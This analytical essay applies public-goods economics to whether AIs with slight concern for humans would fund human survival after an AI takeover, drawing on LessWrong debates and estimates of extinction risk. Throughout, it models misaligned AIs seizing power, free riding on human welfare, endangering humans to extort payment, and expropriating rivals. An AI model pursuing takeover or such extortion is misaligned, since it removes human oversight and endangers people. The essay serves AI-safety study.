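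The more two actors care, the more unequal their wealth can be while both still contribute. If both have care weight a, the poorer one contributes only if it owns more than 1 − a times what the richer one owns. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) studies two actors whose preferences match the logarithmic example with a = 0.5, where both contribute as long as the richer owns less than twice as much as the poorer. At a = 0.01, the richer can own only about 1 percent more. Two AIs with slight concern for humans would therefore need almost exactly equal wealth for the neutrality result to apply to them.

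With the four unequal AIs, the neutrality result doesn't apply to transfers to or from the dominant AI, because that AI is the only contributor. Provision rises by 0.01 for each unit it gains from the others and falls by 0.01 for each unit it loses to them. Transfers among the three free riders leave provision unchanged, but only because none of them contributes before or after the transfer.

So if all the AIs care equally, provision depends on how much the largest one owns. Humans would be better off with a single AI that owned all 900 units than with two that owned 450 each, even though the total concern would be the same. This is because each of the two AIs would rely on the other to give. If each gave what it would give alone, provision would be 9 however they divided the resources.

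Sloev and Lianos examine an agreement of roughly this kind, in which no actor would want to scale everyone's gifts up or down by the same proportion. With logarithmic preferences, each actor then gives the fraction a of its resources. In their example, the poorer actor prefers this to ordinary free riding only if the richer one owns less than 1.25 times as much. With care weights of 0.01, the poorer AI would refuse unless the two AIs' resources were within about 1 percent of each other, because with a larger gap it can already free ride completely.

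Some economists have argued that inequality can be good for the contributors themselves. de Meza and colleagues proved that social welfare can rise when incomes become so unequal that only the rich provide the good. Faias and colleagues describe a result by Richard Cornes and Todd Sandler in which free riders hand money to a contributor and everyone gains, since each free rider gives up one dollar but benefits from what all the others hand over. If the AIs' concern were slight, a great many of them would have to take part. A free rider with 50 units and a care weight of 0.01 would gain from handing a little to the dominant AI only if about 1,800 others like it did the same.

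All of this depends on the AIs caring equally. If the dominant AI is indifferent and the AI with 50 units has a care weight of 0.01, moving 100 units from the dominant AI to the other raises provision from 0.5 to 1.5.

Neutrality can also fail when all the AIs contribute. Cornes and Hartley show that if contributors face different costs, moving resources to those who supply the good at lower cost increases provision and benefits every contributor. Faias and colleagues report Andreoni's result that, when contributors get a warm glow from giving, a transfer between two of them increases provision if the recipient is the more altruistic one.

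Having several public goods complicates the model further. Suppose some AIs contribute to keeping humans as they are, while others contribute only to keeping digitised copies of them. A transfer from the first kind of AI to the second would shift spending from living humans to copies. Faias and colleagues describe an exception. If a third actor contributes to both goods, it can adjust its own gifts to offset the transfer's effect, as long as everyone keeps contributing to the same goods as before. Few such actors are likely to exist if contributors of any kind are rare.

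### What happens as the number of AIs grows

The effect of adding AIs depends on whether they bring new resources. Suppose each AI owns 450 units and has a care weight of 0.01. One AI provides 4.5, two together provide 4.52, and no number of them can provide more than 4.55, which is the free-rider-inducing supply of each. This agrees with Chamberlin's result that larger groups provide more in total, but the increase is tiny. If the AIs divide a fixed 900 units equally, total provision falls from 9 with one AI to 4.52 with two, 0.91 with ten and 0.09 with a hundred.

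Andreoni (1988), in *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, showed that as the number of people in a group with unequal wealth grows, the fraction who contribute shrinks to zero. The textbook section *Altruism, Free Riding, and Crowding Out of Private Charity* sets out the first steps of the derivation for people with identical tastes. Each person whose wealth, w_i, is above a cut-off, w*, gives the full difference, w_i − w*, and everyone else gives nothing.

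The cut-off rises with provision, because the more of the good is already paid for, the richer a person must be to want to add to it. If the cut-off stayed well below the wealth of the richest as the group grew, more and more people would be above it, and their growing combined gifts would push it up. The cut-off therefore moves towards the top of the wealth distribution as the group grows, until only the very richest are above it.

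Suppose AIs have holdings spread evenly between 0 and 100 units and a care weight of 0.01. If the number of AIs rises from 10,000 to a million, the number of contributors rises from about 14 to about 140, but their share falls from about 0.14 percent to 0.014 percent. Provision is about 1.01 units in both cases, compared with the 1 unit that a single AI with 100 units would give alone. In the larger group, the roughly 999,860 AIs that don't contribute could all become indifferent to humans without changing provision.

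If tastes differ as well as wealth, the remaining contributors are those with the highest free-rider-inducing supply (the total provision at which an agent stops contributing), and they may not be the richest. A million AIs with varied motives could include a few that own little but care a great deal, and these might be the contributors.

Large numbers of people give to charity, so Andreoni took this result as evidence that a model in which donors care only about the total has "little, if any, predictive power". Andreoni and Payne (2013), in *Charitable Giving*, likewise list the implication that only "a sliver of the population" should give among the model's absurd conclusions. They address this by adding a warm glow to the model.

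The objection is strong for human donors, but an AI that felt no warm glow would fit the original model better than people do.

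## Conditions that change who pays: linear values, timing, uncertainty and coordination

Even an AI that feels no warm glow may not fit the Bergstrom–Blume–Varian model. The model requires income effects, and an AI with linear values has none. It also assumes that all actors choose at the same time, know what the others own and want, pay the same price for a unit of the good, and make no deals. Each assumption affects who pays for humans, and some affect whether the dominant AI matters at all.

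### Linear values

A simple example of values that are linear in an AI's own spending is

u_i = x_i + b_i ln G,

where x_i and G are again the AI's spending on its own goals and total provision, and b_i measures the strength of its concern for humans. Another unit of G is worth b_i / G to the AI and costs it one unit of x_i, so it wants provision to reach b_i and go no further. If the others give R, it gives b_i − R, or nothing if R is already more than b_i.

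Let the dominant AI have b = 10 and a smaller AI have b = 6. As in Olson's simple case, the dominant AI gives 10 and the smaller one, which wanted only 6, gives nothing. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* gives the same result for people whose combined effort keeps a computer system running, where the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work.

Wealth matters here only because it limits how much an AI can give. If the AI with b = 10 owned only 4 units, it would give all 4, and the other AI would add 2 to reach the total of 6 it wants. A dominant AI with b = 10 gives 10 whether it owns a thousand units or a million, so its care weight falls from 1 percent to 0.001 percent as its wealth grows. In the logarithmic example, the same growth in wealth would have increased its gift a thousandfold.

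An AI with linear values therefore has no special role just because it is the largest. If the smaller AI had b = 11, it would provide everything, however little it owned beyond 11 units. Dividing up resources also does less harm. Splitting 900 units among a hundred AIs cut provision from 9 to 0.09 in the logarithmic example, but a hundred AIs with linear values and b = 10 still provide 10 between them. Varian likewise finds that the total effort of identical people stays constant as their number rises, although the best amount for the group increases. For the AIs with b = 10 and b = 6, the best total is 16, where another unit of provision is worth exactly as much to the two of them together as the unit of resources it uses.

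### Committing first

Olson doubted that small members would believe a large member's threat to give less. But the threat works if the dominant AI can commit to giving less before the other chooses. Varian (1990) analysed this case in *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*.

The smaller AI will raise provision to 6 if it would otherwise be lower, and the dominant AI takes this into account. The payoffs below leave out the dominant AI's starting wealth, which is the same in every row.

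| Dominant AI gives | Smaller AI then gives | Provision | Dominant AI's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 17.9 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 14.9 |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 11.9 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 13.0 |

If the dominant AI gives 6 or less, it only saves the smaller AI money. The dominant AI therefore chooses between giving 10 and giving nothing, and it prefers to give nothing. Provision falls from 10 to 6, and the smaller AI, which cares less, pays for all of it.

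Write b₁ for the dominant AI's concern and b₂ for the other's. The dominant AI gets b₁ ln b₂ by free riding and b₁ ln b₁ − b₁ by paying. It free rides if

b₁ ln b₂ > b₁ ln b₁ − b₁.

Dividing by b₁ gives ln b₂ > ln b₁ − 1, or b₂ > b₁/e, where e is about 2.718. For b₁ = 10, the threshold is about 3.7. If the smaller AI has b₂ = 3.5, the dominant AI gives 10, but if b₂ = 4, the dominant AI gives nothing and provision falls to 4, so humans can be worse off because a second AI cares about them more.

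The logarithmic example has almost the same threshold when care weights are small. With a care weight of 0.01, an AI that owns 900 units and moves first still gives 9 units if the next AI owns 50. If the next AI owns 450, the first AI gives nothing and total provision is 4.5 units.

Humans do better if the AI that cares less moves first. It gives nothing, and the dominant AI then gives 10, the same as if they had chosen at the same time. Varian shows that an auction for the first move would produce this order, because moving first instead of second is worth about 9.1 units to the smaller AI and 4.9 to the dominant one. The smaller AI would be free riding on a gift of 10, and the dominant AI on a gift of only 6. But AIs may have no such auction, and the first move could go to whichever AI is fastest.

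Varian also proves, for two contributors with much more general preferences, that provision is never higher when they give in turn than when they give simultaneously. A laboratory test, *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (2009), supports the prediction that giving in turn lowers provision, although some late movers punished early free riders by giving less than was in their own interest.

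The theorem concerns a good that actors can supply in any amount. If human survival is instead all or nothing, it can help for the actors to choose in sequence. When two AIs choose at the same time, as in the volunteer's dilemma, both could hold back by mistake even if each were willing to secure human survival alone. If one chooses first and the other can see its choice, the second will act whenever the first has not.

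Taking turns can save humans even when neither AI would pay the full cost. Suppose survival costs 1 and is worth 0.6 to each of two AIs. If the first contributes 0.41, the second will contribute the remaining 0.59, so the first gains 0.19 and the second 0.01. This works only if the first AI knows fairly precisely what survival is worth to the second. If the first offered 0.39, the second would refuse to contribute the remaining 0.61.

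### Not knowing what the others want or own

AIs may know less about each other than these examples assume. Varian considers a first mover that doesn't know how much the second mover values the good. The first mover gives less than it would if it were certain that the second mover valued the good less.

Suppose the dominant AI, with b = 10, moves first. It thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other AI has b = 2 and a 20 percent chance that it has b = 20. If the other AI has b = 20, it will bring provision up to 20 anyway, and the dominant AI's contribution will only reduce how much the other AI gives. The contribution helps humans only if the other AI has b = 2. Once provision G is above 2, another unit is therefore worth 0.8 × 10/G to the dominant AI, so it stops at 8 instead of 10, and humans get 8 if the other AI has b = 2.

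The effect is much larger when the dominant AI thinks the other AI is more likely to care strongly. Once it puts that chance above about 46 percent, it does best to give nothing. If the other AI turns out not to care strongly, it gives 2, a fifth of what the dominant AI would have given had it known.

Private information can also reverse the ranking of simultaneous and sequential giving. *On Sequential and Simultaneous Contributions under Incomplete Information* (Bag and Roy, 2008) identifies conditions under which average total giving is higher when people can see earlier gifts, even though early givers have a reason to leave the giving to later ones. One possible reason is that an actor who cares a lot and sees that others have given little no longer has reason to hope that they will give enough.

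Shi, Fabrizi and Lippert (2025), in *Voluntary contributions to a public good*, find two opposing effects in a model with two contributors. Simultaneous giving better discourages free riding by contributors who place a low value on the good, while sequential giving better discourages it by those who place a high value on it. To raise the most, a fundraiser should allow sequential giving if high valuations are common or are much higher than the low ones. If caring AIs are rare and their concern is slight, this suggests that humans may be better off when later givers cannot see earlier gifts.

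AIs might also hide how much they own, which makes the neutrality result less likely to hold. *Neutrality and the private provision of public goods with incomplete information* (1994) finds that a transfer then leaves provision unchanged only under additional conditions. Every type of actor, rich or poor, must be contributing, and the transfer must not reveal anything about what others own or make an actor's private knowledge less useful. The seizure of a data centre, for instance, could show other AIs how much the victim had owned, and they might change their contributions in response. When concern is slight, few AIs contribute, so the first condition would usually fail anyway.

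### Unequal costs

Cornes and Hartley found that neutrality fails when contributors need different amounts of resources to supply the same protection, because the one who loses resources then cuts protection by a different amount than the recipient adds. Suppose AI A uses 2 units of resources to supply one unit of protection for humans, AI B uses only 1, and both contribute. If 2 units of resources move from A to B, each can keep spending the same amount on its own goals if A supplies 1 unit less protection and B supplies 2 units more. Protection would rise by 1 unit if they stopped there. But because that is more protection than they had planned for, both shift a little spending back to their own goals, so the final increase is smaller.

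An AI can gain by never learning to protect humans efficiently, because another AI may then provide all the protection. In an example from Cornes and Hartley, two actors each have one unit of income, and each actor's payoff is the income it keeps multiplied by the total amount of a shared good that the two provide. If the good costs both actors 1 per unit, they provide 0.67 units in total and each has a payoff of 0.44. If one actor's cost doubles, it stops contributing and the total falls to 0.5, but its payoff rises to 0.5 because the other actor now pays for all of the good.

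With linear values, the AI with the highest ratio of concern to cost supplies all the protection, even though it may not be the one that can do so most cheaply. Suppose the dominant AI has concern b = 10 and a cost of 1 per unit, while the smaller AI has b = 3 and a cost of 0.5. Alone, the smaller AI would supply 6 units and the dominant AI would supply 10. Together, the dominant AI still supplies all 10 at a total cost of 10, although the smaller one could have supplied them for 5. Varian describes this as the "wrong" agent exerting the effort. If the two could trade, the dominant AI could hire the smaller one, and it would want to buy more protection at the lower price.

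### When protection is only as good as the worst effort

All these examples add the AIs' gifts together, which suits food or energy but may not suit every threat to humans. Suppose each AI has to keep its own factories from poisoning the atmosphere, and a single careless one could kill everyone. Human safety then depends on the AI that makes the least effort. Varian calls this the weakest-link case and compares it to a city wall of uneven height, which is only as good as its lowest point.

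No AI gains by being more careful than the least careful one. Many equilibria are possible, from no effort up to the level that the AI with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost would choose. Varian expects the equilibrium with the most effort, since every actor prefers it. Even then, the least concerned AI determines how safe humans are. If that AI is indifferent, the dominant AI's concern doesn't protect humans unless the dominant AI can pay or force the indifferent one to take care.

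Adding more AIs is dangerous in this case because, if their costs and concern vary at random, a very careless one becomes more likely. When gifts add up, a larger number instead helps humans by making a very generous AI more likely.

### One ruler, many rulers and coordination

If AIs can make binding agreements, the amount they provide no longer depends on a single AI's concern. The two AIs with b = 10 and b = 6 would agree on 16 units, and the total would rise if either cared more. Forethought compares such coordination with a single decision-maker and with many that act separately. Its examples are about people, but the algebra also applies to AIs.

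N actors share total resources B equally. One version of Forethought's formula gives each actor the preferences

u_i = √x_i + k√G,

where k measures concern for the shared good. A single decision-maker stops when another unit is worth the same to it in either use, which happens at G = k²x. Since x is everything it doesn't give away, the share of resources going to the shared good is k²/(1 + k²).

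If N actors decide separately, each keeps only (B − G)/N for its own goals. Each has less than the single ruler had, so it has more pressing uses for another unit. They stop adding to G when G = k²(B − G)/N, which makes G's share of B equal to k²/(N + k²).

If they coordinate, each unit that one actor gives brings N units in total, because the others each give one too. This has the same effect as multiplying k by N, and the share becomes Nk²/(1 + Nk²). With k = 0.1, the shares are as follows.

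| Number of actors | Uncoordinated | One decision-maker | Coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 1% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.0001% | 1% | 99% |

Dispersing power is either very good or very bad for the shared good, depending on whether the actors can coordinate, and the outcome under a single ruler falls in between. If coordination looks unlikely, someone who wanted humans to survive would have a reason to prefer one AI that cares slightly about humans to a hundred such AIs.

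The ranking changes with the preferences. Forethought also considers 10 billion people who share $100 trillion and for whom, as in its galaxy example, neither good loses value as they get more of it. Each values a dollar spent on simulations of themselves 5 billion times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. A sole ruler spends $400 on personal needs, the rest on simulations and nothing on the shared good. The 10 billion people also spend nothing on it if they don't coordinate, but they spend $99 trillion on it if they do. This requires at least 5 billion people, because each person's dollar must bring in enough money from the others to make up for how little that person values the shared good. By the same reasoning, ten AIs that each valued their own goals a thousand times as much as the shared good would give nothing to it even if they coordinated perfectly.

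This example fits a future filled with happy civilisations better than the survival of existing humans. A caring AI would probably value the first resources that keep humans alive far more than those that add the trillionth person. If provision has diminishing returns but private spending does not, as in the example with b ln G, Forethought finds that one ruler spends as much on provision as many uncoordinated actors combined.

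A sole ruler can also do better than actors who coordinate. Forethought shows this with

u_i = min(1, x_i) + kG,

where k is between 0 and 1. The first unit spent on an actor's own goals is worth 1, and any more is worth nothing. With 1,000 units in the world, a single ruler keeps 1 and gives 999. If 900 actors share the same 1,000 units and k is 0.001, a coordinated gift of one unit each is worth only 0.9 to each of them. They all satisfy their own wants first, which takes 900 units, and give the remaining 100. An AI with limited ambitions would be a good ruler for humans, but many such AIs would use up much of the surplus.

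If an actor instead sets aside a fixed fraction of its resources for the shared good, regardless of what those resources can achieve, neither coordination nor the distribution of power affects the total. Forethought thinks this describes how people give today. An AI that did this would not free ride, and its care weight would exactly predict its giving.

### Whether AIs could reach a deal

Varian found a way for two actors with linear values to reach the best total without anyone forcing them. Each first announces what fraction of the other's costs it will cover, and then both decide how much to give. If the dominant AI, with b = 10, covers slightly more than 40 percent of the smaller AI's costs, the smaller one will supply 10 units, and the dominant AI will pay about 4 instead of 10. The smaller AI has a similar reason to subsidise the dominant one. In equilibrium they provide 16 units,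 for which the dominant AI pays 10 and the smaller one 6.

But the AIs might refuse to join the scheme. Saijo and Yamato (2009), in *Fundamental impossibility theorems on voluntary participation*, point out that designers of such mechanisms usually assume that everyone takes part. A non-participant still enjoys the good, so each actor compares joining with letting the others go ahead without it. The smaller AI gets 10.6 by joining and 13.8 by staying out, since the dominant AI then gives 10 by itself. The dominant AI gets 17.7 by joining and 17.9 by staying out, in which case the smaller AI gives 6.

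Saijo and Yamato prove that this is a general problem. When there are two AIs with these preferences, an AI that joins contributes its own b, and provision rises from the other's b to the sum of both. Joining is worthwhile only if the other's b is less than 1/e of the sum, or about 37 percent. The two shares add up to 100 percent, so they cannot both be below 37 percent, and at least one AI always prefers to stay out. With more actors, the cases in which everyone wants to join become rarer and eventually disappear.

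Forethought has similar doubts about contracts that take effect only if enough parties sign. A contract that needs every signature fails if one party refuses, while one that needs 90 percent gives each party a reason to rely on the others. In a model of a thousand people who value the shared good at 1 percent of their private one, the 90 percent contract succeeds about a third of the time. An actor that expects such a contract might also change its values so that it no longer cares about the shared good, since nobody would then ask it to contribute.

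Software may allow agreements that people cannot make. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that AI agents might be able to base their choices on each other's source code. Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2004 that players who submit programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as Bob and Sally's unlit street. Bob and Sally could each submit a program that pays only if the other's program is identical.

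*Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025) studies a rule for larger groups in which each player commits to match the average contribution, rounded down. If one player refuses to give anything, the average falls and the others give less, until all contributions reach zero and the free rider loses the good too. The rule has the same weakness as a contract that needs every signature, because one indifferent or faulty AI could stop the good from being provided. The AIs would need to know which of them cared before deciding whom to include.

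*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) suggests that commitment devices could help agents pay for public goods together, but notes that many agreements rely on a source of information about the physical world. For example, code alone can prove that an AI transferred money, but not that humans received food.

The power to commit can also help an AI exploit others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes credible commitment as "dual-use" because it can make joint projects possible but can also enable extortion. The dominant AI with b = 10 could do both at once by binding itself to give 4.2 units if the smaller AI gives 11.8, and nothing otherwise. If the smaller AI refused, it would provide 6 units alone, which is slightly worse for it than accepting. Humans would receive the full 16 units, but the smaller AI, which cares less about them, would give nearly three quarters of that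 total.

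## What AI researchers argue about a powerful AI's slight concern for humans

So far each AI's care weight has been an assumption. Researchers disagree about whether powerful AIs would care about humans at all, and about how much good a little concern would do. Nobody has seen an AI decide whether humanity lives, so both sides rely on argument and forecast. Much of the debate is in essays and comment threads on the forum LessWrong, and most of the numbers in the debate are personal guesses.

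### What it would cost to keep humans alive

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives detailed estimates in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (Greenblatt, 2025). He supposes that AIs have seized nearly all power against their developers' intentions and are expanding industry as fast as they can. If the AIs take no precautions, the side effects of this expansion kill everyone, perhaps by boiling the oceans.

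The AIs could avoid this by first moving people into shelters. They would lose resources mainly through delay, because distant galaxies move permanently out of reach while the AIs wait. Greenblatt expects a delay of probably less than a month and very likely less than a year, which would probably lose them less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually control. Preserving Earth as well, by doing more of the early building in space, might take up to a year but would probably still sacrifice less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their brains, might sacrifice about a trillionth. To look after humans later, the AIs could give them a whole star after a few decades, which Greenblatt considers negligible next to the loss from the delay.

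Christiano had given similar figures in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023). He guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of its resources.

Yudkowsky (2024) notes in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for Earth. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he wouldn't pay unless he wanted to. Similarly, an AI that is completely indifferent to humans and has nothing to gain by sparing them wouldn't do so just because the loss would be small. Greenblatt agrees, but he and Yudkowsky disagree about how likely such an AI is.

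### Greenblatt's forecast

Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85 percent chance that the AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them. He gives a 20 percent chance that a small motivation would not be enough, because the AIs might be too impatient to accept a month's delay, be racing each other, or never get round to something so unimportant to them. Together, these estimates imply a roughly 70 percent chance that a small motivation exists and is enough. He also gives a 30 percent chance of a much stronger motivation, worth more than a thousandth of an AI's resources, which improves the odds slightly.

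Industrial expansion is only one of the dangers he considers.

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| AIs that want to kill or alter humans | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover assume that expansion has not already killed everyone. Greenblatt estimates that the overall chance of extinction if AI takes over is about 25 percent. In the other 75 percent of cases, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average, so the expected toll is about half of humanity. He counts drastically changing people without their consent as death, but not uploading people who would agree to it.

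Greenblatt calls these "pretty low-effort notes", and his estimates have changed. In a comment on Soares's essay, he first gave a one-in-three chance that a takeover would kill everyone. He later cut his estimate from 50 to 20 percent for the death of more than 99 percent of people. After publishing the notes, he became more pessimistic again and raised his estimate from 25 to 35 percent for industrial expansion killing most people. In the same comment, he put the chance that AIs intrinsically care enough to spend a ten-billionth of their resources on humans at only 35 percent.

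Humans could survive without keeping control of their future. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that even slight AI support for human welfare would probably prevent extinction and could let people live well, while leaving them almost none of the resources beyond Earth.

### A slight preference need not buy a slight share

A commenter on Greenblatt's notes objected that the estimate confuses valuing something slightly with spending a small share of resources on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of the fruit budget on apples. An AI might likewise prefer a universe with humans in it, other things being equal, and still spend nothing on them. If saving Earth means giving up one galaxy out of a billion, the AI loses a hundred billion stars, and it may value other uses of them more.

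Greenblatt replied that he would call this a slight preference, whereas by slight caring he means that the AI would actually allocate a billionth or a trillionth of its resources to humans. By this definition, the commenter's AI has a care weight of zero, while Greenblatt is estimating the chance that an AI has a small positive one. The distinction clarifies the terms but doesn't show which kind of AI people are likely to build.

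Whether a powerful AI's slight concern would save humans depends largely on whether the AI has linear values, because the most an AI with linear values would give up for humans stays the same however much it owns. Suppose that limit is five galaxies and that human survival requires a billionth of all resources. If there are a billion galaxies, the AI gives up one and saves humans. If there are ten billion, saving humans would take ten, so the AI lets them die. An AI with logarithmic values would make the same choice in both cases.

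Some of the commenters expect AIs to think in absolute amounts. One called it "absolutely bonkers" to suppose that a superintelligence would share the human habit of ignoring scale, because that habit would make it worse at many other tasks. Another estimated that an AI could use the matter needed to support one person in minimal comfort to do as much computation each second as all of today's computers could do in about 3 billion years.

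Greenblatt asked in return whether humans who found a planet of aliens would kill them to turn the planet into computers. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. People care both about how matter ends up arranged and about how they treat those who already exist. He concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement would have no reason to spare humans.

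Yudkowsky expects AIs to always want more because, if training gives an AI a jumble of a hundred goals, at least one of them can probably always benefit from a little more energy. This explains why an indifferent AI would take Earth's sunlight, but it doesn't show that the AI's values are linear. An AI with logarithmic values would also always want more energy, yet it would still give up a billionth of what it had for something it cared about slightly. Yudkowsky presents his essay as a reply to people who think the size of the solar system will protect humans even if AIs don't care about them, and his argument is enough to answer them.

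Forethought gives a different reason to take linear values seriously. Very wealthy actors soon satisfy any wants that have diminishing returns, so their linear wants determine most of their spending. Actors without linear wants are also less willing to gamble, for instance by trading secure resources near Earth for distant ones that someone else may already occupy. Forethought expects these actors to end up with a small part of the total. Forethought is writing about people, but if the same is true of AIs, the dominant AI is likely to have linear values. The AIs that would reliably give up a small share for humans would then mostly be ones with few resources, although they might hold some of those closest to Earth.

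Even an AI that sets aside small shares for many causes may leave humans out. Arnault's fortune would cover about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, but Yudkowsky points out that there are far more possible things to spend $77 on. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes argued similarly that if an AI had an enormous number of minor concerns, together they might use up whatever it was willing to lose by slowing down.

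### Whether the AI would care about humans in the right way

Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling humans, but he doubts this would save anyone. People who want to preserve nature might still remove its parasites and suffering, and he expects an AI to treat humans similarly, keeping an improved imitation of humanity rather than the people now alive.

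On the If Anyone Builds It website, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine an AI with millions of small preferences, one of which is for "free people getting what they want". The AI might grant every wish, including the first wish for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, because they are the most numerous. Soares and Yudkowsky offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. They argue that the AI's other preferences would distort a weak preference about humans, and that friendly behaviour in today's models is little evidence of what those models would do with far more power.

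Christiano and Greenblatt think some respect for existing agents is a fairly natural motive. Christiano notes that human societies spend far more than a trillionth of humanity's income (about $100 a year) on protecting the environment and on respecting gods that most of them don't believe in. He expects AIs, like humans, to acquire their preferences by a messy process, and he knows of no plausible account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that they won't care about humans at all. Greenblatt thinks a small preference like this is reasonably likely to appear even if developers do only the alignment work that is commercially useful.

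One critic answered that this generalises from a single example, since humans are the only advanced minds anyone has studied. Another argued that respect for existing people's actual wishes is such a narrow target that, if AIs had a decent chance of hitting it, researchers would already have solved most of the alignment problem. These objections weaken the analogy with humans, but neither includes a probability. Greenblatt's later estimate of a 35 percent chance of intrinsic concern seems to fairly reflect how little anyone knows.

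The kind of respect AIs have for humans also affects which of them would act to protect humans. A commenter on Soares's essay suggested that AIs might learn to respect the boundaries of any creature that already exists, so they would leave humans alone but have no wish to create them if there were none. Such an AI might refuse to kill people itself but feel no duty to stop another AI from doing so. It would then not see human survival as a public good that it wanted someone to provide. It would not free ride, because another AI's restraint is no substitute for its own, but humans would be safe only if every AI able to kill them held back, which would make their safety a weakest-link problem. This last step goes beyond what the commenter wrote.

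### Paying an indifferent AI to wait

Greenblatt's reasoning gives grounds for doubting that humans would die out if the dominant AI didn't care about them, since it might still keep them alive for a reward. When someone asked how much of his estimate of AIs' slight motivation to keep humans alive depended on such rewards, he guessed 60 percent, with intrinsic concern making up the other 40.

The traders he has in mind are far away, and include aliens that the AI might meet later and agents it will never meet. The AI might cooperate with agents it will never meet because it can predict that they would do the same, an idea known as acausal trade. Soares has written that one version of this idea looks like "mumbojumbo" to him whenever he examines it. Another commenter thought that distant buyers might prefer humans frozen, or in a pleasant zoo. Greenblatt said he would be surprised if the highest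 bidder wanted something that people would consider as bad as death.

A smaller AI that cares about humans would be more like an ordinary buyer. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that good AIs might make a deal for humanity, but neither they nor Greenblatt works out its terms. The arithmetic below extends their debate.

Suppose a smaller AI will own a millionth of all long-run resources and has a care weight of a thousandth. It would devote a billionth of all resources to humans, which is enough to cover Greenblatt's estimate. An indifferent dominant AI loses at most a billionth by waiting until people are safe. If the smaller AI gives the dominant one slightly more than it loses by waiting, both are better off and humans live. If keeping humans as uploads is acceptable and takes only a trillionth of all resources, the smaller AI would have a thousand times what it needs.

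The dominant AI could charge more than its costs, since no one else can sell the same thing. The higher price would hurt the smaller AI but not humans, unless the dominant AI overestimated what the smaller AI would pay and the deal fell through. If several AIs wanted to buy, each would again have a reason to let the others pay.

Timing is a bigger problem, because the AIs would have to agree before industrial expansion made Earth uninhabitable, when almost everything they owned was still on or near Earth. They could pay with a millionth of the universe only if the dominant AI would accept a promise of it. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) suggests that advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't.

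If one AI is willing to pay to protect humans, an AI that is indifferent to them has a reason to endanger them deliberately and demand payment to stop. Otherwise, it would have nothing to gain by doing so. Forethought warns that a group able to coordinate on something all its members value may be easier to threaten with something they all dislike. It doesn't expect threats to leave the group worse off overall by the group's own standards, but the threats in this case would be to harm humans.

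### Why a dominant AI might take instead of trade

The smaller AI owns a thousand times as much as it is offering to pay. A dominant AI that could easily seize all of it would have no reason to settle for the payment. Whether humans can survive the dominant AI's indifference therefore depends on how secure the smaller AI's property is.

Theories of war give some grounds for hope. *Freeing Thucydides* summarises the standard argument that even a country almost certain to win would prefer a settlement reflecting its advantage, because it would suffer losses by fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies this bargaining model to conflict between humans and AIs of roughly human ability.

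The same model can be applied to the two AIs. Let s be the smaller AI's share of all resources, p the probability that the dominant AI wins a war, and k what the war costs it as a share of everything. Assume that the loser is left with nothing and that the dominant AI has linear values. It expects p − k from fighting and keeps 1 − s in peace, so it prefers peace if

s < (1 − p) + k.

An AI that owns a millionth of all resources is safe from the dominant AI if the dominant AI's chance of losing a war, plus the share of resources the war would use up, is more than a millionth. This condition may not be hard to meet. If the dominant AI had a 1 in 100,000 chance of defeat, it would leave the smaller AI alone even if the fighting used up no resources.

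Humans would need to hold only about a billionth of resources, but they would probably be much weaker than the AIs. Christiano thinks that even a moderately advanced AI civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from humans to far less than a billionth by spending far less than a trillionth of its resources. If he is right, humans could not defend even that share. A smaller AI could help protect humans because it might be strong enough to keep its property when they are not.

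Goldstein points out that the bargaining model stops being useful when one side is vastly stronger, because that side loses almost nothing by fighting. The model doesn't explain, for example, how people treat the ants they step on. He also argues that shifts in power make peace hard to maintain. If the dominant AI will be much stronger next year, it can accept a deal now and break it later, and the smaller AI knows this. Partly for this reason, he proposes capping increases in AI capabilities.

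Diminishing returns would make seizure less attractive. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) asks what humans would have to pay a misaligned AI not to attempt a takeover. If the AI has linear values and a 50 percent chance of success, the price is more than half the universe. Forethought then considers an AI whose satisfaction from wealth w, in dollars, is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w).

This AI gains almost nothing from wealth beyond the first thousand dollars. It would accept about $394, even if it thought there was only a 51 percent chance that humans would pay. In general, the method works only if the AI considers payment more likely than a successful takeover, so it fails with an AI that is nearly certain of winning.

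If a dominant AI already owned almost everything and its values had diminishing returns, it would gain very little from taking the last millionth and could lose everything if defeated. It would have a strong reason not to attack a smaller AI unless it was almost certain to win. But Forethought's other argument implies that the dominant AI is likely to have linear values.

Property rules might protect the smaller AI even if it could not defend itself. Guive Assadi argues in *The case for AI property rights* that AIs would avoid violent expropriation because each would fear being next. Expropriation could also hurt AIs that were not robbed, since others would stop working and investing. Assadi believes these incentives would protect humans as well.

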